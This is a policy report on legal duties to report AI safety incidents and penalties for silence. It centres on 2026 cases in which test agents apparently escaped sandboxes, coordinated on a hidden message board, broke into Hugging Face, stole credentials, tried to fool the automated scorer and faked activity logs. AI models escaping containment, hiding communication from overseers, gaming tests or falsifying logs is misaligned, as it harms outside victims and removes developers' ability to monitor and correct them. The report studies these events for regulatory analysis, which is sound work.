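# Liability, executive accountability and reputational penalties for failing to report AI safety incidents

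## AI incidents, the duty to report them and the penalties for silence

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes the limits set for it. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report the most serious of these events to a state office. New York and Illinois have passed laws that share California's definition of a reportable event, a "critical safety incident", and the European Union's AI Act requires certain providers to report a "serious incident". Aviation, nuclear power and medicine had reporting duties long before AI did, and their regulators have had time to see how companies behave when an honest report is likely to hurt them.

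There is no single agreed definition of an AI incident. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) include both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They distinguish both from hazards, which are flaws in a system before anything has happened. For example, a test machine is a hazard if it has an internet connection that its owners believe they have closed. If a model finds the connection and gets onto the internet but does not interfere with anyone's systems, that is a near miss. If it breaks into a company's database, that is an event that caused harm.

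Non-reporting means not filing a report that the law requires, filing it late, or filing one that is false or misleadingly incomplete. It is separate from failing to tell the public. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers in California notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and no rule requires them to tell anyone else. So a company can obey the law without telling the public about an incident, and it can miss a legal deadline even if it publishes everything.

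### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the 2026 debate over these duties stems from one event. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. OpenAI ran its agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet.

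The warning signs began in the spring. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent in a training run on 8 May needed files from the internet to finish its task, and it tried but failed to get around the block on its access. On 12 May another agent in a similar position left a note in a shared internal software store, asking whether anyone had the file it needed. By the next day other agents were finding such notes, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and at about that time an internal OpenAI team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

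OpenAI had two more chances to act before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and it ran until the software store crashed late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, tightened its settings and told the vendor about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant.

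On 8 July, agents got out again by another route. They were looking for anything that might help them pass the test and guessed that Hugging Face had it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of the company's production systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from end to end. The company had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and had contacted law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI did not halt the tests until after a new alert on 19 July. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents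 had stored outside the company. The two firms compared their evidence and found that it matched.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice and eight weeks after its staff had seen agents on the internet. In the August report, the company concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI also gave three outsiders six days on site, under terms that excluded the company's own response from their investigation. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorized message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,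 and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators also revised OpenAI's July explanation that the models were hunting for the test's solutions. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Two other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests, the first in April. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026).

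### Not noticing, not reporting, reporting falsely

Commentary on these events often treats every late disclosure as concealment. Three different failures can lie behind one, and they call for different remedies.

Anthropic found its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not known about them either. A duty to report that starts at discovery, as California's does, doesn't apply to a company that hasn't noticed its incidents, and may even reward it for not reading its logs. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, similarly warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly.

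The closest example of a cover-up in 2026 is ambiguous. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had applied pressure. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, also reports that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. If the report arrived on time, OpenAI did what European law required while keeping the incident from the public.

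The Hugging Face chronology falls somewhere between these two failures. One team saw the agents' behaviour in May, on-call staff saw more of it in June, and the leaders who could have ordered a halt say they did not understand it in early July. Whether OpenAI "knew" depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. A rule that counts only what executives know gives everyone below them a reason not to pass bad news up.

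A prompt report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a developer could report a breach within days but omit that its staff saw the same behaviour two months earlier, giving the authority the wrong idea of how long the company had had to act. Such an omission would be easy under the American state laws, which, as Arnold and Llerena note, require little more than a date and a brief summary. But an early report can also be wrong in good faith. Closer examination showed that OpenAI's July explanation of what the agents were trying to do was wrong, but nothing suggests that the company meant to mislead. Punishing every such error would mostly encourage companies to report late or write as little as possible.

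### Why authorities want reports

The most urgent reason to report an incident is that people may still be in danger. One of Anthropic's models published a harmful piece of software that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic told the affected organizations on 27 July, about three months after the earliest of its incidents. They had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not start repairs until then. Industry accepts at least this reason for reporting. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, lists timely notification of the right people as a purpose of sharing information.

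Reports also let other companies learn. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's incidents and Meta's both happened in tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the contractor's involvement in Meta's case. An authority that held the first report could have told all of Irregular's clients to check their test machines.

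Learning is also the main argument for reporting near misses, the first recommendation in GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A near miss can expose the same weakness as a disaster while there is still time to fix it. The activity behind OpenAI's alert of 27 June did no known damage outside the company, and a rule covering near misses might have brought it to an authority's attention, though possibly too late. California allows 15 days, so a report on that alert would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

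Reporting also makes accountability possible. People who have been harmed cannot seek compensation from a company they have no reason to suspect, and regulators cannot order fixes for faults they don't know about. Outsiders do not even know how common such faults are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that this company alone has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California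 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two counts probably rest on different definitions, so they do not measure the gap between what companies and outsiders know, but they suggest that it is large.

Wei and Heim looked at reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. People disclose more in confidence than to someone who can punish them, so they stop filing voluntary reports if the office that collects the reports can also fine them. Wei and Heim suggest running a separate system for each purpose, which leaves open what should happen when the same incident belongs in both.

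### Why a company may prefer silence

An incident report is a written record of something going wrong that opposing lawyers will read. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, identifies this legal exposure as one reason developers are reluctant to report, and proposes shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part. Arnold and Llerena point out a further risk, that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that come forward draw more scrutiny than those that do not cooperate.

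Companies also worry about losing customers. Meta's incident became news just after the company had launched its first coding agent, a product whose appeal is that people can leave it to work unsupervised. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the summer's incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and would lose their makers business. His forecast included no figures for lost sales, but executives have to rely on forecasts when deciding whether to disclose an incident.

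Disclosure also makes it harder to carry on as before. When OpenAI made its disclosure in July, it said it was imposing strict controls that would slow its research. The slowdown comes from fixing the problem rather than reporting it, but a company that has told nobody can put off the fix. A company already in trouble has even more reason to delay disclosure. OpenAI officials kept the wiki incident secret while executives were dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to the Reuters report in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

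Companies sometimes have a more innocent reason for staying silent. OpenAI's defence over the wiki, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, was that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. This defence has some merit. Even the Hugging Face breach fell short of California's reporting threshold, a state official told legislators in August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Still, the lack of a standard better explains hesitation over a borderline case than weeks of silence about an incident that the company's own staff had recognized.

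The incentives favor silence because reporting an incident almost certainly hurts a company at once, while silence hurts it only if someone finds out. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July is therefore weak evidence of how the company would handle an incident it could keep secret. Hugging Face had already published its notice, gone to the police and found traces that led back to OpenAI. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence because the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, though the disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when such an admission was probably less damaging than it would have been in June.

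### Four sanctions

Penalties can change that calculation by giving companies more to lose by staying silent. Because a fine punishes the failure to report, a regulator can seek one even if the incident injured nobody. Victims, investors and public prosecutors can sue a company for harm caused by its silence or for misleading statements it made in the meantime. Personal liability puts part of the penalty on the executives and directors who made the decision, who might otherwise leave shareholders to bear it. Reputational damage requires no court or regulator, because it happens when customers, investors, staff and partners trust the company less.

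## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

A regulator can fine a company for not reporting an incident only if the law required a report, and the law probably did not require one for most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026. The United States has no general federal rule requiring developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Older rules cover only some incidents. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. A developer that sees a model behave alarmingly in a test, with no breach and no effect on investors, may not have to report it to anyone.

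A company with no duty to report has no set deadline or recipient. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

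Three American states and the European Union have written reporting duties specifically for AI.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule as California | 1 January 2027 |
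| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for the gravest incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
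| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

### The American state laws

California's law came first, and the other two states copied most of it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Developers of any size must report incidents, but SB 53 provides fines only for large developers that fail to do so.

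A critical safety incident is any one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

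SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

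Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. For example, a developer whose frontier model's weights were stolen would not have to report the theft to California unless it resulted in death or injury.

Under SB 53, the report need only give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to say when staff first noticed the problem, what caused it or who was harmed. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

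Reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the office and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing whether anyone has filed a report. Mission Local reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

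In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amendment that brought the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act close to California's law. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four categories and the same computing and revenue thresholds. It applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

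California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). A developer therefore can't postpone New York's deadline by delaying its own conclusion. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's report is as brief as California's, but the new office can write rules requiring more information after an incident.

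Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers have until 2028 to meet its framework and audit requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Reports go to both the Attorney General and the emergency management agency (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Wei and Heim's warning that people disclose less to someone who can punish them therefore applies most strongly in Illinois, because the Attorney General receives every report from the start. In New York, the receiving office only has to consider passing reports on to the Attorney General.

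### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

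Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, to report incidents to a national regulator (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 55 is more relevant to the breakouts of 2026 because they mostly involved general-purpose models under test.

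Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because a single death counts, even if the link is indirect, the threshold for harm that has already happened is well below California's. The threshold is higher than California's for harm that has not happened yet, because the EU definition has no equivalent of the deception category. The Commission drafted guidance on what counts as serious, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft applies only to Article 73.

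Developers of general-purpose models have a Code of Practice instead. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance with the Act. OpenAI has signed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists its deadlines:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
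- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A report under the Code is also far more detailed than an American one. The first version must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. An honest account of the chain of events would have to include early warning signs that a company could leave out of a California report. Providers send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. They must then submit a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days.

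### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable in California?

The attack falls outside the three categories that require harm, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The remaining category is deception, which Arnold and Llerena analyzed in July, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure.

They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the agents had got round their restrictions and then tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have been using every available means to solve the task, and no public account at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. In August, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. A developer relies on logs to monitor its agents, so faking them is close to what the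 statute describes, and this element looks considerably stronger now than it did in July.

The incident also had to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. This requirement is probably met even though the agents were in an evaluation, because the exception covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI's test used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, nobody designed it with an attack on a real company in mind. OpenAI could argue that any hacking test invites a model to get past controls, but the model was meant to get past only the controls in the test.

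The hardest element to judge is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The incident arguably met it, because SB 53 itself lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just done both. But Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial loss and no injuries is very different from one with mass casualties, and that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions. The statute also gives no baseline for measuring an increase. The attack may have made a catastrophe more likely, or it may only have revealed an existing risk. An incident must meet every element, so doubt about this one leaves the duty to report in doubt.

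The emergency office took the view that the hack did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the outside investigation came out, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

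If the incident had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have depended on what counts as discovering it. OpenAI's responders found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, which would put the deadline at 4 August, long after OpenAI went public. But an internal team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access by about 26 May. If that conduct was already reportable, the deadline was about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

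New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on about 29 May. The law's "reasonable belief" wording would make the May date easier to defend, because OpenAI could not argue that nobody had yet put the facts together. OpenAI could still argue that one team's knowledge does not count as the company's, and both laws leave that question open.

### Did OpenAI owe the EU a report?

Fischer and Presta conclude that the EU definition arguably does not cover the attack. The attack killed or injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. Hugging Face kept the originals of the code that the agents copied, so a claim of serious harm to property would have to be based on the loss of secrecy. A theft of personal data might have breached EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported rogue attacks exposed no personal data.

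The Code of Practice fits the incident much better because it sets a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidance also includes such breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding. By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, though they warn that future ones may not be.

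OpenAI could also have argued that Article 55 did not apply. The article's duties begin once a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI says that the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers make the same point about testing in general, because the Act exempts research.

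This argument has two weaknesses. First, agents built on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the incident, and if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, the exemption would not cover all of it. Second, act legal reads the Code's commitments as covering a model's whole life cycle, so a company that signed the Code may have promised to report events that the Act exempts.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office anyway. According to Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. This may lead to an official answer on whether testing falls under the Act.

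A company can have good reason to file a report that the law may not require. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes filing less risky in a doubtful case. His example is OpenAI's German wiki incident, which fits the legal definition even less well than the Hugging Face attack does. OpenAI had just said publicly that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and Hennis argues that a narrow reading of the law would have been hard to square with that statement.

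But it is uncertain whether OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI did. Less than two weeks later, Euractiv wrote in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that it had not.

The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used it for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading its EU reporting duty fairly narrowly and reporting only its worst incident. That reading of Article 3(49) would be defensible, but outsiders cannot test Euractiv's inference without access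 to the filings.

### Where the threshold should be

Arnold and Llerena object to the state laws mainly because a duty to report mass harm gives the government little that it would not learn from the news. They also consider the deception category circular, because a report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but someone has to investigate an incident to know whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and of anything else likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or new abilities in hacking or biology. According to Merken and Scarcella, a bill before Congress would also make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

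The argument for covering internal testing is that companies have the most capable models before anyone else can use them, often with fewer safeguards. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. A law that applies only after release would not cover such tests.

The reporting gap for unreleased models is wider in Europe than in the American states. The definition of an incident in California's SB 53 does not depend on whether the developer has released the model, though a model early in its training may not yet have used enough computing power to qualify. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

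On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's vetoed bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, who has criticized the company's record on these bills, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to many policymakers.

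OpenAI's proposed definition is narrow, however. It covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, and because of the word "could", some failed attempts might too. The wiki incident probably would not, since the agents were posting on a public site and no evidence has emerged that they stole anything. The weeks of activity inside OpenAI's own systems before the Hugging Face attack probably would not either. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still described California's definition as narrow.

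One good reason not to lower the threshold too far is the volume of reports that would follow. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every such attempt were a reportable near miss, companies would file thousands of reports, and California's emergency office, which must review each one a developer files, could easily miss the few that mattered.

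Reporting also takes time from the people trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena would reduce this burden by letting a company send a brief notice first and the details once it has dealt with the problem.

Fairness is the most serious concern when companies can be fined for failing to report. A company should be able to tell, when an incident happens, whether it has to report it. A vague duty to disclose anything "unexpected" would let a prosecutor decide in hindsight what should have surprised the company, and cautious lawyers would respond by telling companies to report everything.

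But this is also an argument against the current laws, which are vague as well as narrow. Under the deception category, a developer has to decide whether a model meant to deceive it and whether the risk of catastrophe has materially grown. Arnold and Llerena, both specialists in the subject, could not say with confidence how the rule applied to the best-known AI incident of the year. A duty to report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission would have a much lower threshold and be easier to follow, because the developer would only have to establish what the model did. The number of reports would probably be manageable too. Even at OpenAI, where California's Attorney General alleges 80-odd losses of control, probably only some reached anyone else's systems.

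Near misses that stay inside a company are harder to define and far more common, so a fine for each unreported one would be difficult to apply fairly. Regular summaries suit them better. The Code of Practice already works roughly this way. As Hennis explains, the Act never mentions near misses, but companies that sign the Code must consider them when they identify risks and decide whether their safety frameworks are still adequate. They do not have to report each one separately.

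California could ask for similar information in the summaries it already receives, which cover a developer's risk assessments but not the events behind them. This would probably require a change in the law. New York's new office may be able to do it sooner because it can add reporting requirements by regulation.

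## How an unreported incident comes to light

An authority that receives no report cannot tell whether a company had nothing to report or kept an incident to itself. Investigators of a plane crash can examine the wreckage, but the evidence of an AI incident is mostly transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, which the developer keeps on its own servers. If an incident leaves no trace anywhere else, it will stay secret unless somebody inside the company discloses it or somebody outside has the power to inspect those records. A company deciding whether to report will consider how likely it is that the incident will be discovered.

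GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by developers, government evaluators and companies that agents had broken into. Someone may still have filed a report in California, which keeps such reports confidential. But no 2026 incident seems to have become public through a legally required report.

### Victims, journalists and independent researchers

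Victims are most likely to notice large, noisy attacks. The attack on Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's account of the company's forensic analysis. The organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. Even a victim that notices an attack may see only its effects. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it but did not know whose system it was. Some incidents have no outside victim. When agents took control of OpenAI's internal software store in June, only OpenAI was in a position to know.

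Journalists and independent researchers find incidents more easily when agents leave public traces, as they did on the German wiki and the RubyGems registry. But journalists and researchers can't compel anyone to answer their questions, and without OpenAI's transcripts, nobody outside the company can settle the disputed claims about RubyGems. When an incident leaves no public trace, journalists depend on leaks from staff.

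### Employees

Employees can reveal an incident that nobody outside the company could detect, and they often know what the company understood at the time. SB 53 protects some of them. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure. The employee is protected even if mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a violation or danger.

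According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and employees who win a retaliation case can recover their attorneys' fees. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish anonymized annual reports based on what whistleblowers disclose.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers an incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also covers only disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who supervise the employee or can investigate the problem, so it did not cover employees who described the wiki incident to the press. An employee who reports an alarming problem that falls short of "catastrophic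 risk" may also be unprotected, unless the problem amounts to a violation of the law.

Federal law has no equivalent yet. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect workers who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

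Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had itself brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety.

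The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Mishandling confidential material can be a legitimate reason to fire someone or a pretext for doing so. Even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not help him, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Staff at other developers now have reason to be careful about what they tell an outside evaluator, whichever account they believe. That makes evaluators less useful for finding out what a company knew.

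### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can read transcripts that victims and journalists never see, but the company usually sets the conditions. OpenAI gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the message board and forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May, as well as an episode between 13 and 19 July in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

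Under the agreed terms, Wijk and colleagues did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, or whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they note.

As a result, their report covers in detail how the agents organized themselves but has little about the people responsible for them. It doesn't establish who at OpenAI learned of the May events, whom they told, or why the tests continued. A regulator would need those facts to decide whether a company had reported an incident late. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI's August report gives a chronology, but the investigators did not see it before publication,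 and checking it was outside their remit.

OpenAI voluntarily gave the investigators more access as their work went on. It first offered two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts.

Companies can decline to invite outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues knew their report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in, and they say this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. GovAI proposes removing this problem by making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither SB 53 nor EU law requires such investigations.

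### Audits, inspections and subpoenas

An audit can show whether a company has monitoring procedures and whether its staff follow them. One might have revealed that alerts at OpenAI were not reaching the people who could stop a test. But an auditor who looks at a sample of records once a year could easily miss a single incident among millions of transcripts. Wiener's vetoed bill would have required annual outside audits. SB 53 does not require them, and Illinois will require them only from 2028. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, but an evaluation shows what the model can do now, which is only indirect evidence of what it did months earlier.

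A subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, can reach internal messages that no audit would cover. It works best when the investigator already knows what to ask for. California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and alleges that the company obstructed the investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The Attorney General says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

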